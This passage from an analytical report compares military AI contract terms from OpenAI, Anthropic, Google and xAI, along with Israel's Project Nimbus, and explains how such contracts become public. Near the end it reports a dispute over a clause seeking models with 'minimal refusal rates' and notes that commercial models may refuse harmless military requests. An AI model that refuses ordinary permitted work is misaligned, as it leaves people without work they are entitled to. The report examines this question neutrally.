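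Hegseth did not distinguish new contracts from existing ones. Under the standard commercial clause, an existing contract can change only if both parties agree in writing, so an internal order could not add the language by itself. The Pentagon would have to persuade the supplier to accept the language or make it a condition of the next contract.

The order is also in tension with procurement rules that took effect three weeks later, under which the Department of War's buyers should not make suppliers give up rights in commercial software except by mutual agreement. The two are formally compatible, since the rules make an exception when a public licence does not satisfy "user needs", and a supplier can always decline to sell. But a standard clause leaves little to negotiate. Trope calls the department's approach to rights in AI systems "conflicted", because the department published a detailed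 negotiating strategy in August 2025 and within five months was in open disagreement with Anthropic.

How much the word "lawful" restrains the military depends on what counts as law. The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in a departmental directive, which the department can rewrite without Congress. In the same memorandum, Hegseth created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements", and told staff that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A supplier that wants the department's current internal safeguards to last would need to name them in the contract.

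### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX had acquired xAI, the developer of Grok, in February. Reflection is a young developer of open models. Several of the others sell chips or cloud computing as well as their own models. Breaking Defense noted that Anthropic was not on the list.

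The announcement describes the purpose as "lawful operational use". Oracle (2026) used the shorter "lawful use" in its press release that day. Both phrases show that the companies accepted lawfulness as the general standard, but neither release quotes a contract, so the eight agreements may differ. OpenAI, for example, says its terms also restrict the surveillance of Americans. A cloud provider's agreement raises a separate uncertainty, because the provider can waive its own policy but can waive another developer's restrictions on a model it hosts only with that developer's permission.

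The Pentagon wants the same principle to apply well beyond a few specialist units. It says more than 1.3 million of its personnel used GenAI.mil in the platform's first five months. Civilian agencies may face similar terms. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, by the law firm Burr & Forman, describes an AI clause that GSA has drafted for its schedules.

### Project Nimbus

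Israel reportedly obtained a broader version of this arrangement several years earlier. In 2021 it chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract worth about $1.2 billion that serves ministries and other public bodies, including the military. Employees at both companies objected, and journalists asked whether a boycott could lead the companies to withdraw. Zviel Ganz, a lawyer at Israel's finance ministry, said publicly that the tender terms did not allow the companies to shut down the service or deny it to particular government bodies.

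In December 2024, The Intercept reported that, according to Israeli contract documents, the government had adjusted the winning suppliers' service agreements for Nimbus. It also reported that a Google lawyer had warned colleagues before the award that the company would have to accept a non-negotiable contract on terms favourable to Israel.

In October 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported on leaked finance ministry papers that included a final version of the agreement. The Guardian reported that the companies may not suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. According to a ministry analysis, the government may use any service that Israeli law permits, provided it does not infringe copyright or resell the technology.

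Google describes the Nimbus contract differently, saying that it covers work by Israeli ministries that "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy" and is not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence services. Amazon has generally declined to discuss what its customers do. After the Guardian reported that the agreement required both companies to send Israel coded payments if a foreign court secretly obtained Israeli data, they denied evading their legal obligations. In denying this, they did not say whether they could suspend Israel for breaking a usage policy.

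Part of the disagreement may be about what "our terms" means. Google's statement could be literally accurate if the ministries agreed to terms of service that Israel had first amended. But most readers would take it to mean the policy on Google's website, and the reported documents contradict that reading. Ganz's statement carries particular weight on this point because he made it openly, on behalf of the customer, before the leaks. The reported terms are weaker evidence about Google's claim on military work, because they show what Israel was allowed to do rather than what it did.

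The reported Nimbus terms go further than an "any lawful use" clause needs to. Such a clause widens what the customer may do, but the supplier might still be able to suspend service if the customer broke the law. Under the terms the Guardian described, Google and Amazon could not cut off Israel's service even for a use their contract did not allow.

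## What the disclosed military clauses permit and forbid

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and a day later it published two paragraphs of the contract. Those paragraphs are the best starting point for a comparison because a party to the contract released them. Google's wording is public only through a leak, and only a single phrase of xAI's is public.

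In a hypothetical case that tests these clauses, a military command buys a year of location records from a data broker, covering 200,000 phones in and around an American city. An analyst loads them into a system built on a language model and asks which phones were at a particular mosque on Fridays and later passed near an army base. The records contain no names, but a phone that is at the same address every night is easy to match to a person.

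The military has bought data of this kind. US Special Operations Command bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users, according to Laperruque's *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026). If only one per cent of those users were American, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans. The Defense Intelligence Agency has also bought Americans' phone locations without a warrant. The Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's lawyers had approved this, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026).

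### "All lawful purposes"

The first published sentence lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", provided each use fits applicable law, the Pentagon's operational needs and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The requirement to follow applicable law adds nothing to "lawful", and the Pentagon decides what its operations require. The protocols could limit use, but the published text does not name any, and the Pentagon writes many of its own. Any firm restriction therefore has to come from the sentences that follow.

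Under this sentence, the search of the location records need only be legal, and US law is unsettled on whether it is. Before OpenAI amended the contract, Fortune (2026) reported experts' concern about a legal gap that lets the government analyse purchased data on Americans at a scale that can feel like mass surveillance. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking required a warrant. Laperruque points out that the executive branch has never publicly explained how buying the same kind of data complies with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, and that no independent court has decided the matter. In practice, the analyst would need only the approval of the command's own lawyers.

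### Weapons and other high-stakes decisions

OpenAI's announced red line is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract is narrower, forbidding use of the system "to independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore adds no requirement for human control beyond those in other rules.

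The main rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons, but it does not require a person to approve each strike. A weapon that met those conditions could arguably use an OpenAI model without breaching the clause. The Pentagon could also loosen the directive on its own.

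The word "independently" further narrows the ban. A model that proposes targets for an officer to approve is not directing a weapon independently, even if the officer approves them almost automatically. Laperruque cites Lavender, an Israeli targeting system whose users spent less than a minute on each AI-generated target and described themselves as a "stamp of approval". OpenAI's published clause doesn't set a minimum for how carefully a person must check each target.

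Similarly, OpenAI's red line rules out automating other high-stakes decisions, but the contract clause covers only those that already "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under law or policy. The contract paragraph ends by requiring that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems be tested before deployment, a requirement taken from Directive 3000.09.

OpenAI said it was confident that its models could not power autonomous weapons under the deal, partly because of safeguards outside this clause, such as running the models only in the cloud. That is a reasonable argument that such use is unlikely, but the safeguards don't make the clause itself any stricter.

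### "Unconstrained monitoring"

The second paragraph, on intelligence work, requires the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) and Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence agencies. The Pentagon must also follow its own directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". The key prohibition is on "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities".

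The wording is awkward, but the natural reading is that the listed laws and orders are the constraints. Monitoring that follows them therefore counts as constrained, and the contract allows it. These laws and orders allow a great deal of monitoring. As Laperruque notes, the government relied on one section of FISA to collect Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade, and on Executive Order 12333 for programmes that gathered data on millions of people.

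Under this text, the command could probably run its search. It could say that it was looking for foreign agents and following the executive order, and argue that records on open sale are not "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave a similar reading of the original wording, concluding that it left location, browsing and financial data from brokers "up for grabs". If the command described the search as base security, it might also claim that the rules for "intelligence activities" did not apply.

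The paragraph's last sentence bars use for domestic law enforcement except as permitted by other law, including the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of the armed forces as police. Like most of the published text, the sentence restates a rule the Pentagon already has to follow.

Repeating the law in a contract still has some value, because it lets OpenAI claim a breach of contract if the Pentagon breaks the law. But OpenAI would first have to argue that the Pentagon, which usually interprets the law for itself, had acted illegally. Tillipman (2026), a procurement lawyer, adds in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that a contractor's remedies generally arrive too late to matter.

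### Whether the contract fixes today's law

OpenAI said that its contract with the Pentagon refers to surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", and that the Pentagon would therefore have to keep to the current standards even if those laws and policies changed.

The published wording fixes the version of one document at most. Only Directive 3000.09 has a version date, 25 January 2023, and the sentence containing that date is about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. The years 1947 and 1978 are when Congress passed the two statutes. If they fixed the version, the contract would apply FISA as it stood in 1978, without later amendments, which can't be what anyone intended. "Applicable law" normally means the law in force when someone acts.

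The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, found that almost all the legal opinions on OpenAI's claim considered it mistaken, though the claim was arguable for the dated directive. Tillipman was more cautious, because outsiders cannot assess how the contract fixes the law without seeing the rest of it. One sentence in a definitions section would be enough to fix the law. But if the contract has such a sentence, it is odd that OpenAI did not quote it when answering this question.

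The difference would matter to the analyst if the Pentagon dropped its requirement for a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The command would still need such a purpose if OpenAI's account is right, but probably not under the published wording.

### How publication led to an amendment

OpenAI negotiated the agreement in a few days and announced it hours after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. Objections came quickly. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott of OpenAI helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store, according to Tillipman. Lawyers and policy experts questioned the agreement's wording. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to answer thousands of questions himself on X.

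A user on X asked whether the Pentagon could obtain or analyse commercially available data at scale under its contract with OpenAI. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, replied that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". However, The Intercept cited a declassified 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that described the government, including the Pentagon, collecting such data.

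Altman went to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to rework the contract. On Monday 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI published two sentences of new contract language. Axios reported that the two sides had agreed on the language but had not formally signed it. Altman told staff that the company should not have rushed the announcement, which "just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

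The amendment named "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", whereas the original had mentioned only "private information". It did not change the permission for "all lawful purposes", the weapons clause or the limits on high-stakes decisions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer whom thezvi quotes, called the surveillance language a significant improvement but noted that it did not address, or purport to address, autonomous weapons.

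This is good evidence that disclosure can alter a term. Employees and customers can protest against a secret contract, but they need to see its text to point out that two words leave out data from brokers. The correction closely matches that criticism, and Tillipman attributes it to public backlash rather than to any formal legal review.

It also helped that OpenAI had publicly promised unconditional red lines, so critics could compare the clauses with that promise. Its models were not yet ready for use on classified networks, according to thezvi, so the parties could rewrite the terms without interrupting any military work. The Pentagon also seems to have thought it was conceding little. One official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

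The argument continued after publication because OpenAI still withheld the rest of the contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Department of Justice, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clarify matters only by releasing it. He thought either OpenAI knew its red lines were "fake" or it understood the contract differently from the Pentagon. Bullock thought it made some sense that a defence contractor might not be allowed to publish an important contract, and noted that Anthropic had not published its own.

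### What the March language forbids

Under the new text, nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The text also states that the Pentagon understands this to rule out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through "the procurement or use" of commercially acquired personal data.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, imagined how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer would get round the wording. (Carson co-founded a political group that lobbies for AI safety regulation and receives some of its money from Anthropic.) The lawyer would first argue that "surveillance" does not cover analysing purchased records, because the clause mentions FISA, where the word refers to intercepting communications. The lawyer would then argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" both suggest something that continues over time, so a single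 query about who went to a mosque and then booked a trip would be neither.

That argument would cover the analyst's search almost exactly, but the new sentence expressly includes the "use" of commercially acquired data. That word would have almost no effect if none of the three verbs could ever apply to analysing purchased records. Courts generally try to give every part of a contract some effect, which weakens the argument. Carson himself thought the language would go beyond existing law if the Pentagon applied it in good faith, and thezvi reproduces his view in full.

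The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are a bigger problem. The EFF, a digital rights group, objected that the government has insisted for years that it collects Americans' communications only incidentally, while targeting people abroad. Such words were already in dispute in 2013, when a senator asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. He answered "No, sir", and then "Not wittingly". Documents leaked by Edward Snowden soon showed that the agency routinely did so.

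Tillipman argues that the contract needs either a definition of domestic surveillance that covers foreseeable incidental results or procedures for handling them. Without either, "intentionally" may "swallow the prohibition".

How much this helps the command depends on what it bought. If it had bought worldwide records to look for foreign agents, it could say that the American phones were included incidentally. That would be harder to say about records from one American city. The March text therefore probably forbids the search, though the Pentagon's lawyers would have some basis for arguing otherwise.

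If the opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", limit the ban, the contract would still permit surveillance that the law allows. Tillipman thinks the phrase could instead reinforce the ban, but finds the limiting interpretation more consistent with the rest of the published text.

Lawyers also disagreed about the phrase "the Department understands". Carson's imaginary lawyer would treat it as weaker than a plain "this limitation prohibits". Another lawyer, quoted by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, thought the phrase might help a court decide what the parties had meant, but would not stop "applicable laws" from being a "moving target".

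The protection may not cover everyone in the city either. FISA counts citizens and lawful permanent residents as US persons, but not a student or engineer on a temporary visa. If the contract uses that definition, the command could deliberately track the student's phone, provided the law allowed it. The location records would not show who owned each phone.

### The exclusion of intelligence agencies

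OpenAI also announced on 2 March that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services. This may be the strongest of the new limits, because those agencies buy a lot of data and have broad surveillance powers. But the limit does not appear in the language OpenAI quoted, and the company says only that the Pentagon "affirmed" it.

Accounts also differ on how the parties could lift the exclusion. OpenAI's post says that serving these agencies would take "a new agreement", while Altman wrote on X that it would take "a follow-on modification to our contract". A modification would be easier, since it would only amend existing terms. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place", so OpenAI did not present the exclusion as permanent.

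Rozenshtein said a real exclusion would be in the contract, not a tweet. Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe the contract contained the provision, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of pressing intelligence work such as analysis for the war against Iran.

Even a binding exclusion would leave gaps. Laperruque asks whether intelligence staff could use the system while serving on a joint task force, or get another part of the Pentagon to run a search for them. The command in the example is not an intelligence agency, so the exclusion would not stop it from searching the records and might not stop it from passing the results to the NSA.

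Whether the exclusion covers an organisation can depend on its formal label, as with US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations. Paul Nakasone, now on OpenAI's board, used to lead Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that when OpenAI announced the exclusion, it had a separate $3.5 million contract to give Cyber Command "AI platform training". The contract does not contradict OpenAI's statement, because Cyber Command is formally a military command, not an intelligence agency. But many people who read that the NSA was excluded would not have expected its closest military partner to be a customer.

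### Anthropic's two prohibitions

Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to a declaration quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. As described there, neither ban depends on the law or Pentagon policy. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) states that the company largely accepted "all lawful use" apart from these two restrictions.

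Anthropic meant to forbid some uses that are legal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The company objected to use in lethal autonomous warfare because of reliability, saying it had never tested Claude for that purpose and was not confident it would work safely.

The analyst's search would almost certainly break Anthropic's terms, even if the Pentagon's lawyers approved it, because a search covering 200,000 phones in one city is mass surveillance in the ordinary sense. This is the main advantage of Anthropic's wording over OpenAI's, whose meaning depends on rules that the government interprets.

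Anthropic's wording also has gaps. The court and the complaint describe its prohibitions without giving the full clauses, and thezvi notes that "domestic mass surveillance" is not a standard term in American law. The word "mass" also leaves surveillance of individuals outside the ban. If the command used purchased records to follow one named citizen for a month, neither prohibition would apply. OpenAI's amended March language has no such threshold and, on its face, would forbid this. Critics of OpenAI's deal tended to overlook that its amended text is stricter than Anthropic's on this point.

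Anthropic and the Pentagon traded draft language for three months, and much of the difficulty was over short phrases. In one draft, the Pentagon promised "appropriate human oversight" and the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers saw "as appropriate" as a loophole, because the Pentagon could decide that an override was not appropriate.

According to thezvi, who relied partly on private sources, the Pentagon eventually offered to drop most uses of the phrase but insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. If so, the talks failed over something very close to the analyst's search.

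### Google's and xAI's reported terms

Google confirmed on 28 April 2026 that it had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models in classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The Information, a technology news outlet, reported the more detailed wording. Reuters could not verify it, according to The Jerusalem Post.

In the reported text, the parties agree that Google's system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". In contracts, "should" usually expresses a recommendation, whereas "shall" would create a duty. The oversight condition may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If so, the clause would allow mass surveillance with appropriate human supervision, and the command could say that its analyst was providing it.

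The clause is better in one respect, because it expressly includes "target selection", which OpenAI's published weapons clause does not mention. But another reported sentence denies Google "any right to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, calling the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own.

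The Next Web reported that more than 580 Google employees had signed a letter against such a deal the day before the company confirmed it. A week later, Fortune (2026) reported that Google's leadership was still committed to the agreement and was telling staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. The leaked wording was public by then, so disclosure alone was evidently not enough to change it. Google had already withdrawn its pledges on weapons and surveillance, and its critics had no current promise as plain as OpenAI's red lines to compare with the contract.

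Hardly any of the text of xAI's agreement is public. A defence official confirmed in February that the company had signed an agreement for classified use of its Grok model, and xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI did not respond to Axios' questions. Unless the agreement contains unreported restrictions, the command could run any search its lawyers considered legal.

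The table applies each set of terms to the location search and to two other uses, assuming that the Pentagon's lawyers consider all three lawful.

| Terms | Searching 200,000 phones in a US city | Following one named citizen for a month | A lethal weapon that chooses its own targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 28 February | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed unless law or policy requires human control |
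| OpenAI, with the 2 March language | Probably forbidden, but open to argument | Forbidden on its face | Same as 28 February |
| Anthropic's two prohibitions | Forbidden | Not covered | Forbidden |
| Google, as reported | Discouraged, and perhaps acceptable with oversight | Not covered | Discouraged unless human oversight is "appropriate" |
| xAI, as reported | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

An unpublished clause could change any of these answers. The Pentagon has released a version of OpenAI's 27 February agreement to The Intercept, but officials blacked out the whole section headed "System Oversight".

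## How the contracts become public

The terms of military AI contracts reach the public through company statements, spending databases, leaks, court cases, securities filings and Freedom of Information Act requests. In most of these channels, the people who choose what to release have an interest in how the contract is perceived.

### Statements by companies and officials

Companies can publish information about their contracts faster than anyone else. OpenAI described its agreement for classified networks within a day of reaching it. It also wrote that the agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". Checking this claim would require both companies' full contracts, which they have not published. When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language, an OpenAI spokesperson sent links to earlier public statements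 by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive.

Even an accurate quotation may not yet be a term of the contract. OpenAI published surveillance language in March, reportedly before anyone had signed it. Official announcements can also change after publication. On 1 May 2026, MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* (2026) listed seven companies that would put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon's page lists eight, apparently because it added Oracle later. A researcher who cites such a page should keep a dated copy.

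Companies also describe letters that the public has not seen. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), told customers that the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk "plainly applies only" to work done directly under Pentagon contracts. He wrote this the day after the Pentagon confirmed the designation in writing. His post is good evidence that a letter arrived on 4 March, but weaker evidence of what the letter covers, because he was trying to reassure customers and the Pentagon might have read its own letter more broadly.

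### Spending databases

Federal spending records list the supplier, agency, date and amount, with a short description of the work. They don't include the rules for using a model, and the amounts are easy to misread. Kundu's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* reported that OpenAI would receive $2 million immediately, but the Pentagon had only obligated that sum, and payment may come much later.

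The best-known public database, USAspending.gov, leaves out other transaction agreements, including the Pentagon's four AI deals of 2025. According to Poulson, the main public source for military AI contracts was the Federal Procurement Data System. In late February 2026, its website began redirecting visitors to SAM.gov, which requires an account to view the records. An older interface for automated queries still worked when Poulson wrote, but few people would know how to use it.

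These obstacles help explain why OpenAI's $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command went almost unnoticed. Poulson found only one discussion of it by a human, a LinkedIn post from a procurement analysis company.

Some entries are false. Ronald Lovelace, a security researcher, inserted two invented $1 payments to OpenAI into the official databases and reported them to the inspector general of the General Services Administration, but they were still there when Poulson published. Poulson had earlier found an invented $1 billion payment from Palantir to itself, which the government later removed. All three were listed as "subawards", payments that a main contractor passes to another firm. Contractors normally report subawards themselves, while a government office files the entries for main contracts, which makes those entries more reliable.

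### Leaks and court filings

Leaks can reveal terms that both parties want to keep private, as with Google's reported Pentagon clause and the Project Nimbus papers. But readers usually see only a few sentences chosen by a source or a reporter, and may not be able to check them. The Nimbus papers are easier to trust than the Pentagon clause because an Israeli official had already described similar terms in public.

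Insiders can also reveal uses that readers of a published policy would have ruled out. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* reported that, according to several OpenAI employees, the Pentagon had used the company's models while OpenAI's 2023 policy still banned military use. The Pentagon had a contract with Microsoft, which held a licence to OpenAI's technology.

Court filings are more formal, but their reliability varies, and a complaint contains one side's allegations. JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) noted that Anthropic's complaint cited posts by President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and that department officials would not comment on active litigation. So for a time, Anthropic's version was the only detailed one.

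A sworn declaration is better evidence, because a witness who lies in one risks prosecution and the other side can challenge it. One revealed Anthropic's looser usage policy for the Pentagon. The government must also give the court the administrative record, which is the set of documents an agency had before it when it made its decision. The Anthropic litigation brought out emails that neither side had published.

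Lawsuits of this kind happen only after a relationship has broken down. OpenAI and Google have not sued the Pentagon over their terms, so no judge has had reason to examine those contracts in the same way.

### Securities filings

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must describe its business and risks to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It can first submit a draft confidentially, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had done. Reuters saw the prospectus before its release and reported on it on 2 October, in an article that Business Standard carried as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October.

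In the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that the president had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using its models and that the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk. It warned that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions attributable to these events". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company also warned of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protections.

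Anthropic described a separate dispute with the Department of Commerce, which in June restricted exports of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure it complied, and the department later lifted the restrictions. Business Standard reported that Anthropic had warned investors of possible similar actions in the future.

The passages reporters quoted concern the financial effects of the Pentagon dispute and do not reproduce the disputed clauses. US securities rules require a company to file contracts that are material to its business, but let it black out confidential details that investors do not need. The Pentagon had initially committed about $2 million under a prototype agreement, and an agreement of that size would hardly be material to a company as large as Anthropic.

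A company can be liable to investors for false or misleading statements in a prospectus, so the filing is good evidence that the events happened. It is weaker evidence of how much they cost, because a company is safer warning about too many risks than too few. The SEC does not vouch for the contents either, and the cover of Anthropic's filing states that the regulator has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

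Anthropic described the effects of the same designation differently to customers, a court and investors. In March, Amodei told customers that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected. According to JURIST, the company told the court that month that it stood to lose millions in government and private contracts. By October it was warning investors of possible material losses. These statements can all be true, since a small share of customers may account for a lot of money, but a reader who saw only one would get a one-sided account.

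### What FOIA lets the government withhold

FOIA generally gives an agency 20 working days to respond to a request, but the wait can be much longer. *OSD/JS on Scale AI HQ08452290064* (Cox, 2024) is a request to the Pentagon for contracts and other papers on an award to Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI systems. The Navy had already said that the Office of the Secretary of Defense should have the records. That office logged the request on 6 December 2024 and later estimated it would finish by 23 April 2025. MuckRock, a site that hosts such requests, still lists this one as awaiting a response and shows no correspondence after the estimate.

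Four of the nine exemptions matter most for an AI contract.

| Exemption | What an agency may withhold | How it applies to an AI contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified national security information | Can cover missions, networks and capabilities; judges usually defer to the agency |
| 3 | Information that another statute protects | One statute shields proposals and confidential technical information that companies submit for other transaction agreements, for five years |
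| 4 | Trade secrets, and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government | Can cover prices and technical methods; harder to apply to a clause the Pentagon wrote |
| 5 | Internal advice and drafts, often called deliberative material | Can cover drafts passed around inside the Pentagon; does not cover a signed contract, which is a final decision |

The commercial exemption became easier to use in 2019. Until then, many courts required proof that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in a case about supermarket data and held that information is confidential if its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The agency normally asks the company what it wants withheld, so an AI developer can influence how much of its contract the public sees.

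The deliberative exemption protects candid discussion within government. It is a poor fit for drafts the Pentagon has sent to a supplier, because the supplier is negotiating for itself rather than taking part in the agency's internal discussion. A requester might therefore be able to obtain the drafts the two sides exchanged, which would show what each side asked for and gave up.

If a requester sues, the agency has to justify each redaction to a judge, usually in a sworn declaration. It must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. Requesters have begun to ask for evidence of use as well as contracts. The War Horse, a non-profit news organisation, is suing over the Pentagon's refusal to disclose how senior military officials use generative AI, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose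 Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026). Requests under state and local laws have made many police surveillance contracts public.

Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, requires public bodies including the Ministry of Defence to publish a notice of each contract it covers, even if nobody requests one. If the contract is worth more than £5 million, they must normally publish a copy within 90 days, and the same applies to significant later changes. The ministry can still withhold text for national security, or to protect sensitive commercial information if the public interest in secrecy is strong enough. It can also exempt a contract from the Act on national security grounds. A British agreement for AI on classified networks might be as secret as an American one, but the public should be able to read more of a contract for ordinary office use without suing.

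### The September 2026 release

On 8 September 2026 The Intercept reported that it had obtained more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It had sued under FOIA with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The pages include the agreements from the summer of 2025 and later amendments. They contain only one company's contract for deployment on classified networks, OpenAI's. The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent papers.

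The agreements cover much more than access to a model. All four provide for two-way information sharing. The companies may receive test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on its AI strategy. Google's agreement states that the company will "inform DOD and CDAO strategy" (CDAO is the Pentagon's AI office). Google was also to brief officials, in both classified and unclassified settings, on how adversaries use AI, and to lead seminars on "responsible AI".

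Engineers and policy staff from each company would join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, in which participants discuss how they would respond to an imagined crisis. The companies also agreed to forecast risks from their next models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, called this a conflict of interest, because a company would be reporting on the dangers of its own products, and wanted independent assessments instead. Her objection is strongest if the Pentagon relies only on the companies' forecasts, but a developer knows things about an unreleased model that an outside assessor would struggle to find out.

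OpenAI's contract of 27 February 2026 added a clause on placing company engineers with military units to help staff set up and use the system. The engineers could go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace. An engineer working with military users may see far more of how OpenAI's models are used than an employee in San Francisco. What the engineer is allowed to report back to the company could depend on secrecy rules and unpublished clauses.

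All four agreements also mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher, argued that this casts doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI said they placed on military use. The wording shows that the companies accepted work on autonomous systems in 2025, but not that they agreed to build autonomous weapons, since the term could also cover a supply drone or a program that patches computers. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions about their contracts.

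The redactions cover some of the most important passages. Later versions of the agreements added items for the companies to deliver, but officials removed the descriptions of those items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI's "System Oversight" section is blacked out, and readers cannot tell from its heading whether OpenAI checks how the military uses the system, the military checks how the system behaves, or both.

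The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI documents it received. OpenAI may have negotiated more oversight than its competitors, but the government had not yet handed over their contracts for classified networks, where a similar section would most likely be.

### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

One of the released documents was a version of modification P00003, which expanded OpenAI's 2025 agreement. OpenAI's deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security use that "have minimal refusal rates". Khlaaf took this to mean models with few safeguards or none. The phrase could also have a milder meaning, because a commercial model may refuse harmless military requests, such as summarising a report on explosives. The document did not specify which refusals the Pentagon wanted to reduce.

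The Intercept had good reason to think the text was final. Its request covered only signed contracts and expressly excluded drafts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. In a separate document signed on 6 February 2026, OpenAI and the government recorded that the company had agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

The Intercept asked the government to confirm that the clause was in the final agreement. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit replied that the document was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

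Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant at the Pentagon, then suggested in an interview that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the executed contract. He thought the document might be a draft but was not sure. He promised a full account of how officials came to release it and said he would look into whether the Pentagon could share the correct version, but he then stopped responding.

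OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document "appears to be an earlier draft proposed by the Department before we provided feedback". According to Evans, OpenAI rejected the language, the Pentagon agreed to remove it, and OpenAI "has never agreed" to such a term.

Days after the first withdrawal, the government's lawyer stated that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss later said the phrase did not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". His statement is narrower than OpenAI's denial because it leaves open whether the phrase was in a version that the two sides have since replaced. No corrected document appears to have become public by early December 2026.

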